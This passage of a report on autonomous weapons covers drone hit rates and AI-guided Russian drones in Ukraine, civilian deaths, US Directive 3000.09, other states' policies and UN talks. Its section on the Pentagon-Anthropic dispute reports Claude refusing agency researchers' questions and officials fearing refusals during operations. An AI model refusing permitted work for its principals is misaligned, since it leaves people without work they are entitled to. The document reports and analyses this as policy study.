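Maksym Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies, told Reuters in 2024 that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. For new pilots the rate could be as low as 10 per cent. He predicted that drones guided by AI would hit about 80 per cent of the time. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine.

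Other estimates for drones flown by hand are broadly similar. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, put his team's success rate at 43 per cent. He counted a flight as a success only if the drone reached the intended target, the team identified it correctly and the charge exploded.

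The figures for guided drones are less reliable. Makarchuk's was a forecast by an official promoting the technology, and Bondar's doesn't come from a randomized trial. Better units may have received the modules first, or units may have used them mainly on easy targets in good light. Still, an improvement from 15 to 75 per cent is so large that a fair test would probably confirm some of it.

However, these figures provide little evidence about the benefit of letting software choose targets. If a pilot can see a tank and mark it before the jamming starts, lock-on already provides most of the improvement. Searching adds hits mainly when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, or when an army wants to attack without a pilot. A useful trial would compare searching drones with lock-on drones in the same jamming and count everything each type hit.

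The evidence from Russian sources is no better. Life.ru's *Перегрузка ПВО на 400%* repeats an estimate that AI raises the "effectiveness" of drone operations by 40 to 60 per cent, but doesn't define effectiveness. According to Obozrevatel, Rob Lee, a military analyst at the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, says automatic target recognition in Russia's long-range weapons often produces a significant number of false positives, and that nobody should ever use it without human involvement. He doesn't give a false-positive rate.

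### The V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone then in use on the Sumy front. Its key feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself, according to the intelligence statement in Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The drone's computer uses a Jetson Orin, a civilian module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a wingspan of 1.2 metres and a flight time of up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour.

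Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes a weapon that compares camera images with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. But according to Telegraf, Beskrestnov said in September 2025 that one of these drones had attacked crowds at a market. The software could have mistaken market stalls for military vehicles, or someone could have set it to look for crowds.

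A pilot could even have chosen the market. Early V2Us carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which allowed remote control, but by September 2025 Beskrestnov had examined three wrecks that had no modem. A modem shows only that a pilot could have intervened, since an operator might use the link just to watch. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published before the strikes of 2026, the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

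Prosecutors in Kharkiv knew of 16 V2U strikes in their region by 28 January 2026, according to Racurs. To calculate a hit rate, they would also need to know how many V2Us Russia launched there and what each was meant to hit.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft that Russia makes from plywood, foam and aluminium tubes.

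Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that no pilot was steering the drone, The New York Times reported that August. They think someone programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where its software searched for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around the building. If the officers and experts are right, the software chose a target, but the drone hit something else.

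They based this conclusion on several kinds of evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wrecks had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for remote control. Officials said the computer's data was unencrypted, so experts could read it. The experts found terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognize and attack.

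The missing antennas don't prove that the drones choose their own targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could be following a route set before launch. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable without a control antenna, although the cable spool would normally reveal this. The computer alone doesn't prove it either, because the same module can handle navigation, lock-on or a search for targets.

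The code is much stronger evidence, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates has no use for software that recognizes propane tanks. But it shows only what the drone could do. To establish what happened in its last few seconds, investigators would need a log or video from the flight, and an attack drone's explosion usually destroys both. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to detonate, and their article didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

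The investigators' account is still the most plausible one available. On 3 July, three days before the strike, 24 Kanal reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. General Cherry, a Ukrainian company, said its interceptors had shot some down in late June. The company had a commercial reason to publicize the threat, but Beskrestnov had described the same design independently of the petrol station strike.

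Recognition errors may have played no part in these deaths, since the software may have correctly identified a propane tank and then steered the drone badly. Whether the tank was a lawful target depended on facts the camera couldn't show, such as whether the station supplied the Ukrainian army. A detector that found every propane tank in Zaporizhzhia without error could still select mostly unlawful targets if few of the tanks were military objectives. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in a city had largely determined before launch whether its target would be lawful.

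### A drone that has lost its target

On 2 December 2026, Russian drones hit several districts of Kyiv. One drone damaged the National Opera and the German embassy. The attack killed ten people in the city and surrounding region, according to Obozrevatel. Beskrestnov told Ukrainians that jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so Russia was using autonomous guidance and hitting the capital practically at random.

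According to RBC-Ukraine, he also said that when jamming makes Shahed drones (the long-range type that Russia calls Geran) lose a target, they normally keep looking until they run out of fuel. That day, he said, the algorithm was deliberately different. Stanovych (2026) describes the change in the headline *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, meaning wherever they are.

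If he is right, somebody in Russia chose something like the "go for broke" tactic in Kish and colleagues' model. Russia loses almost nothing by using up a drone that has lost its target, and circling over Kyiv gives air defences time to shoot it down. With the earlier figures for a military that suffers little from its mistakes, the best threshold falls to 0.09 if the munition is worth nothing. But even a threshold of 0.09 doesn't justify attacking at random in a city where far fewer than one object in 11 is a military target. An attacker would prefer to do so only if it expected wrong strikes to do it almost no harm, or saw some benefit in them.

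The hits may have other explanations. The Ukrainian analyst Oleh Katkov argues in 24 Канал's *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты* that Russia trains its software to recognize city traffic and cars. He says this explains explosions near the opera house and a shopping centre, which would mean the drones hit the kinds of targets they were built to find. Lee thinks Moscow has become more willing to risk killing foreign diplomats in central Kyiv, in which case the hits would reflect where Russia chose to send the drones.

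Beskrestnov also had a reason to emphasize the algorithm, because he was answering accusations that Ukrainian jamming steers drones into homes. The burnt-out car park isn't enough evidence to tell which account is right, though a flight log might be.

Russia makes similar accusations. In Sputnik's *How Ukraine Weaponizes Drones to Terrorize Russian Civilians* (2026), the Russian diplomat Rodion Miroshnik alleges that Ukrainian programmers write AI specifically to attack passenger buses. He says nearly 170 buses had come under fire that year and 43 people had died. Sputnik, a state outlet, offers no code or wreckage to support the allegation about AI. Even if the counts are correct, pilots could have chosen the buses.

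### Who would count the wrong strikes

A pilot who watches a drone hit a bus has video of the strike. The autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so the units that launched them would need another drone, a satellite or footage from the ground to learn what they had hit. Not transmitting protects a drone from jamming, but it also makes the drone's mistakes harder for its own side to detect.

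Russian channels have been offering money for videos of Shahed strikes, and Beskrestnov thinks the purpose is to analyse how well visual navigation works. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts see the recent daytime raids as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems. So Russia may well be measuring its errors. But navigation error is the distance between where a drone lands and its destination, so a direct hit on an apartment block counts as a success if the block was the destination.

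Under a programme that officials call the Army of Drones Bonus, Ukrainian drone units upload video of their strikes, receive points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for equipment. The video review makes it harder to pass off a farmer as a soldier than it was in Colombia, and it favours drones that send back video. But the points don't show how often a unit struck the wrong object, unless units also have to submit those strikes and reviewers record them.

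Autonomy probably increases both hits and wrong strikes when the alternative is a drone that jamming has disabled. In a hypothetical group of 100 drones that lose their links, five hit a target anyway and the rest crash harmlessly. If software that searches for targets lets 40 hit real targets and 15 hit something else, the army gains 35 hits, and civilians may suffer up to 15 strikes that jamming would have prevented. The same software might do better or worse than lock-on drones or artillery. Nobody has published the real numbers for either side.

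The harm from the mistakes depends on where the drones fly, and is probably smallest near the front, where most civilians have left. In Crimea, Ukraine risks killing people it regards as its own citizens, which gives it a reason to be stricter. But that reason doesn't always lead to restraint. Russia claims Zaporizhzhia and its inhabitants as its own, yet it has used the city as a testing ground.

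Russia's use of these drones has grown since the petrol station strike. In July, General Cherry estimated that there were up to ten autonomous Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia area, Interfax-Ukraine reported. By late October, Beskrestnov was counting dozens of attacks a day. The estimates come from different people, but they suggest that neither the three deaths nor the publicity about them led Russia to stop. Russian commanders may have expanded the programme because the drones were hitting more military targets, because they could launch them without pilots, or because they faced few consequences for wrong strikes.

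## National policies on reliability and human judgment

Little is publicly known about what rules, if any, an autonomous Molniya had to satisfy before Russian units launched it at Zaporizhzhia. A defence ministry can try to limit wrong strikes by setting a maximum error rate, requiring realistic tests, making senior officials approve each new weapon, or requiring a person to approve each attack. The United States has published an unusually detailed policy, which relies on tests and senior approval. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

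### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers weapons that select their own targets as well as "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

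The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the human judgment required by US policy means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not controlling it manually. Once people have made those decisions, the weapon may find and attack targets by itself. American officials wrote in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although news reports often state that it does.

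A commander could therefore exercise judgment by choosing a patch of ocean that holds only enemy warships and releasing a weapon there for half an hour, without anyone having to look at the individual ships. On a busy highway, the directive would still require care and compliance with the law of war, but the word "appropriate" wouldn't specify how many minutes or vehicles were too many.

The testing rules are more specific. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. That would rule out relying on a random split of one collection of images. A realistic trial might also have exposed the overconfident Air Force targeting program. The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Testers can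 measure those time and area limits, much as they can check a mine's self-destruct timer.

The directive gives no figure for recognition errors. It tells designers to minimize failures, but its glossary explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is reasonable up to a point, since a weapon that never fires has no false positives but is useless. But people who live near the target may not accept the error level that satisfies a commander who counts only friendly losses.

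The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so numerical thresholds may exist for particular weapons. If they do, outsiders can't tell whether they limit the share of wrong identifications or only the rate of mechanical and software faults.

A weapon's measured reliability also depends on what counts as an error. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. Suppose software wrongly lists a man as a fighter, an officer orders a strike on him by name, and the missile kills him. One could call this unintended, because the officer meant to kill a fighter. But a tester who compares the order with the impact would record a success. By that measure, a weapon could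 have an excellent record even if a third of the names on the list were wrong.

### Who has to approve a weapon

New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that testing is adequate given the harm a wrong attack could do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they must also verify that someone will monitor for changes in the data or surroundings that could cause failures.

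Under the directive, a substantial change in the algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review. This is one of its better features, because good results in one place may not carry over to another.

Many weapons don't need the senior review. The lock-on drones common in Ukraine would count as semi-autonomous, because a pilot selects the vehicle to attack. A drone sent to look for any tank of a particular model would need review, since the directive states that a model of tank isn't a "specific target group". Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles or other equipment are also exempt. Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably have been exempt in its automatic mode.

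The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, among other things. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which makes its coverage of target-suggestion software very uncertain. It covers software that cues targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon, but may not cover a program such as Maven, which assembles a target list for many different weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Either approach could help if it brought target lists under the testing rules, but would help much less if testers looked only at the software, because the failure that preceded the Minab strike was apparently in a database.

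The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate section on testing, so on paper a weapon would still need tests, but the reviewing officials would no longer have to verify them. In 2017, a deputy secretary set aside the 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions when the department needed weapons that didn't meet it.

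Congress has since made such waivers harder to hide. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to notify Congress of them. Other laws require the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of these provisions stops the department from granting a waiver or changing the directive.

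### Speed as policy

The January 2026 AI strategy didn't amend or mention Directive 3000.09, but it changed what officials would have to justify. The Department of War listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements Congress hasn't written into law. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

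Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board's power could arguably extend to parts of it, though the strategy leaves this unclear. The new law on notifying Congress concerns waivers under the directive, so a board that removed a testing requirement without a waiver might argue that it had nothing to report.

The strategy also calls for the latest commercial AI models to be available to the military within 30 days of public release. That deadline is hard to reconcile with careful testing of any system that selects targets. Commercial models can change sharply between versions, as the Vals AI tests showed. If a weapon relied on such a model, an update could well be substantial enough to require a new senior review. The conflict is hypothetical so far, because the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any leading general-purpose model in an autonomous weapon.

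### Two ideas of an unreliable model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who decides when a model is reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use commercial models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not agree to the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but said today's leading models weren't reliable enough to power them.

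The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardize operations and put American forces at risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If both men meant what they said, they disagreed less about deploying autonomous weapons soon than about whether a supplier should be able to veto how the military uses its product.

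In March, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one designation invalid and ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

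Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found that fear reasonable and didn't require proof that Anthropic meant harm.

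Anthropic worried that a model would attack the wrong target, while the government worried that it would refuse to work. Both are reliability problems in the ordinary sense, but a purchaser who focuses on refusals may get a model that is easier to use and no better at recognizing a school. The ruling concerns procurement powers and doesn't settle whether Amodei was right about accuracy, but it may still discourage other suppliers from attaching conditions.

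### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that American forces depend on.

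The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Whoever writes the requirement therefore decides what counts as reliable. If the requirement is to find 90 per cent of fighters and flag no more than 3 per cent of everyone else, software that meets it is reliable, even if most of the people it flags aren't fighters. The memorandum separately requires robustness, which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Robustness is closer to what a soldier needs, but the memorandum sets no numerical standard for either.

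The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment." It places responsibility on commanders and agency heads and calls for AI that respects the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in the introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this puts accountability inside the military instead of with outside regulators. A new directive could keep the existing wording on judgment, or it could rely on a commander's general responsibility for whatever a weapon does. The second option would be weaker, since a commander can be responsible for an attack without having had any chance to judge it.

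A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). His argument was largely military. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to use their airspace, and a government might withdraw that permission if an American weapon killed its people. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on fielding such weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

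In terms of the threshold formula, Gallego is saying that L is large. The United States might lose an airbase because of one wrong strike in a friendly country, and an airbase is worth far more than most targets.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Testimony to Congress on 16 September still cited the 2023 text, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The department may be late, or it may have finished a version it hasn't released. For now, outsiders can judge a weapon only against the 2023 directive.

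The debate over the rewrite has sometimes understated what that version covers. It requires developers to test whether the AI in a weapon is robust and whether they can reprogram it quickly when it misbehaves. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the version lacks specific testing protocols for AI, and it does lack detailed ones, particularly for language models.

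### Proposals for a person in charge

Some senators have proposed legal requirements that the directive lacks. MeriTalk describes a bill by Elissa Slotkin that would prohibit lethal drone strikes using AI without explicit human authorization. It also describes one by Adam Schiff that would require a designated commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. A third bill, by Kirsten Gillibrand, would restrict fully autonomous weapons.

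The bills' effect would depend on what a person has to authorize. If an officer must approve each target, the bills would rule out a drone that searches for tanks after losing its communications link. If the officer may approve a whole mission in advance, the bills would change little, because the directive already expects a commander to decide on the mission.

Reviewers can also approve a target without checking it. The Israeli officers who described Lavender approved names in about 20 seconds each. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law could address this by requiring that reviewers see the underlying evidence and have time to reject the target. That would demand more than a signature,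 and commanders would probably resist it in a fast battle.

### When refusal needs a reason

In late September, Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A corrected version followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

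According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, anyone who denies a request must explain why in writing. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester alerts the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services won't repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give temporary or conditional approval when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. The announcement says that none of this authorizes breaking the law or compromising public safety.

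Several of these are sensible. Two services shouldn't spend months repeating the same test on the same gun. A drone interceptor also has fewer chances to kill civilians than a weapon that targets people or vehicles, although it may hit friendly aircraft or drop debris.

The record-keeping is troubling because an official who refuses to approve a weapon creates a document that goes to a central task force, while the announcement mentions no matching record of approvals that turn out badly. An official who is 80 per cent sure that a weapon is safe may have wanted to wait for another test, but the memorandum adds a personal reason to approve the weapon now, without making it any more likely to be safe. A log that also recorded every wrong engagement after a hurried approval would let the department see whether it was saving lives overall.

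On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change, the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt is meant to have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent also reports that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary may delegate powers he already has. The project is also developing a way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding.

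A Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers beside the operators could reveal problems sooner, but it would also let an organization whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons judge whether they work. The provision may not survive, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as shaky.

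### The case for speed and its critics

Hegseth argues that the enemy's methods now change faster than the Pentagon can approve a response. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that he said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced the new command. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force made the same argument to Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*), contrasting a slow bureaucracy with a fast-moving threat.

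Delay can kill people. Suppose an anti-drone gun would stop two deadly attacks on a base each month. A six-month review would let twelve attacks through. If it prevented only one equally deadly accident with a friendly helicopter, the base would have been safer without the review. But the review is worth the delay if the base is next to a civilian airport and nobody is attacking it, or if 500 bases are about to install guns with the same defect. A rule that treats every delay as a risk rightly includes the attacks, but it should also include the accidents that a review would prevent.

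There is also a reasonable case against putting a number in the directive. The share of correct identifications depends on how common fighters are, so a 90 per cent requirement might permit a program in one place and forbid it in another. A single score for the program would therefore be meaningless, and defenders of flexible wording can fairly say that a commander needs to judge each setting.

That is an argument against one universal number, but a policy could still require measurement. Developers could have to report how often a weapon flags non-targets in stated conditions, and commanders could have to estimate how many non-targets are in the area before they use it. Officials would still have to decide what was acceptable, but they would have to see these figures first. The directive's demand for "sufficient confidence" lets an official leave the estimate unstated.

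Supporters of autonomy also argue that it will protect civilians. The US government told other states in 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less collateral damage, and the June memorandum repeats that AI can make operations more precise. This may well prove true of some weapons, which is a reason to test them against the existing alternative. A department that believed the claim would have little reason to withhold the results.

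Not all critics of the faster approach want to field weapons more slowly. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. On this view, testing speeds adoption because operators trust a system whose limits they know. Horowitz's claim that militaries want their weapons to work leads to the same conclusion.

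### Fewer people to find the errors

Both sides' arguments depend on somebody noticing when a weapon fails. Directive 3000.09 assigns much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. The office sets standards for collecting data after fielding and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have passed rigorous tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, after an internal review identified functions it considered redundant. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut didn't halve the amount of testing, but it left fewer people in the office best placed to tell a service that its test was too easy.

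The older testing system also had faults. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon policies didn't fully match leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting feedback from users. It made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Advocates of speed could also support early and repeated testing, because correcting a recognition error is much cheaper in a prototype than in 10,000 drones.

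A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, including automatic target recognition. The division meant to help everyone follow the principles had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest. However, the services and agencies that run the projects do most of the work of applying the principles.

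Military Times reports that the council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so some of the detail the directive relies on may not exist yet.

GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Ten projects are also too few to represent all 378. Even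 if GAO had picked them at random, the true share with requirements that weren't aligned could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

Still, the three who didn't know about monitoring are a concern, because an army that stops monitoring a system after fielding it won't discover how much its error rate has changed.

The Department of War has kept its rules on civilian harm but lost many of the people who applied them. Its memorandum *DTM-26-001*, dated 9 June 2026, still lists the department's 2023 instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm among its references. By then, Hegseth had reportedly cut nearly all of Central Command's casualty assessment team. Most of the wrong strikes that would once have been investigated could now go uninvestigated, even if the instruction does not change.

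### Britain, Australia, Israel, China and Russia

Other governments have published less, and their official texts share the American preference for general standards.

| State | Published limit on wrong identifications | Main demand in official texts | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Realistic tests and senior review | No |
| Britain | None | Reliability within acceptable limits, and human involvement suited to the context | No |
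| Australia | None | Controls from design through to review after use | No |
| Israel | None | Analysts independently check suggested targets | Yes, for suggested targets |
| China | None | Human control and responsibility | Unclear |
| Russia | None | Human control, which may consist of limits set in advance | No |

Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. The Ministry of Defence also wants AI to perform as expected within acceptable limits but, like the American policy that refers to "acceptable levels", does not define what is acceptable. A 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds duties to assess risks and makes named senior officers responsible for them.

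The British rules will matter more as targeting becomes more automated. In June 2025 the government announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. It would let one unit find a target and another strike it within minutes. It would also spread a wrong label quickly, so reviewers would need to examine the data entering the network as well as each weapon connected to it.

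Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper. The system relies on legal review, design standards, testing, training, limits for each operation and evaluation afterwards, so no single check has to catch every error. If five independent checks each caught half of the errors that reached them, about 3 per cent would get through. But real checks often share assumptions, and five people who consult the same outdated database provide little more protection than one.

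Israel has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The Israeli military has stressed in public descriptions of its targeting software that analysts must independently examine each proposed target. On paper, requiring a person to verify every target is stricter than anything the American directive requires of an autonomous weapon. If the officers who described Lavender are right, this rule was the least effective in the table at removing wrong names during the weeks when it was most needed, despite being the strictest.

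In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to remain under human control, for people to bear ultimate responsibility, and for states to reduce civilian casualties. The paper doesn't explain how the Chinese military tests recognition software or who may approve an autonomous weapon, so a foreign reader can't tell whether the internal system is demanding or weak.

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022. Russian officials have argued that humans can exercise control without an operator directly controlling the weapon, including by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Such limits can be useful, but a drone instructed to find propane tanks within one Ukrainian city for 30 minutes would satisfy all three. The drone that hit the building beside the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have satisfied them too.

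### What a written policy shows about practice

Governments publish policies partly to instruct their forces and partly to reassure allies, voters and suppliers. A published policy shows what officials were willing to promise, but it is weaker evidence of what units do in difficult conditions, such as when a radio link is failing. In the American, Israeli and Russian examples, practice could differ greatly from policy.

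Policies can still change behaviour. The 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions led to a safer warhead, even though the department later abandoned the deadline. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 may work similarly. A contractor who expects three senior officials to ask about risks to bystanders has a reason to prepare an answer, and may drop some bad ideas before the review.

Outsiders can't measure that effect because nobody announces the weapons that engineers abandon. They could learn more from the records of the reviews. The annual reports to Congress should list how many lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, and the notices should reveal how many times it used the waiver. Comparing the two would show how much the department relies on waivers. But these documents go to congressional committees, and senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether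 the United States has developed such weapons.

The best evidence that a policy restrains the military would be a case where officials rejected a weapon that commanders badly wanted because it mistook too many farm trucks for targets. No government is publicly known to have rejected such a weapon because of a measured false positive rate.

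## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A government that turns down an inaccurate weapon may worry that its rivals will accept one. In the earlier game between two rivals, both could end up worse off if they rushed a system into service than if they tested it. They could gain from promising each other to test, if each could tell whether the other was keeping the promise.

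The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* points out that the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers. That isn't true of the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, and every five years a review conference of the parties decides what to do next.

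The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state formally objects. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls this an effective veto. If each of the 128 parties had just a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a paragraph, and they decided independently, the paragraph would have a 28 per cent chance of being accepted. In practice, governments follow one another's lead and often accept wording they dislike, but a long draft still has many paragraphs that could be blocked.

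On 3 September 2026, the chair of the United Nations group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, cut a paragraph telling states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, according to an automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, but the group adopted the report. Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026) reports that Belgium had already warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

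In return for all this cutting, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted what was left.

### Reliability and predictability

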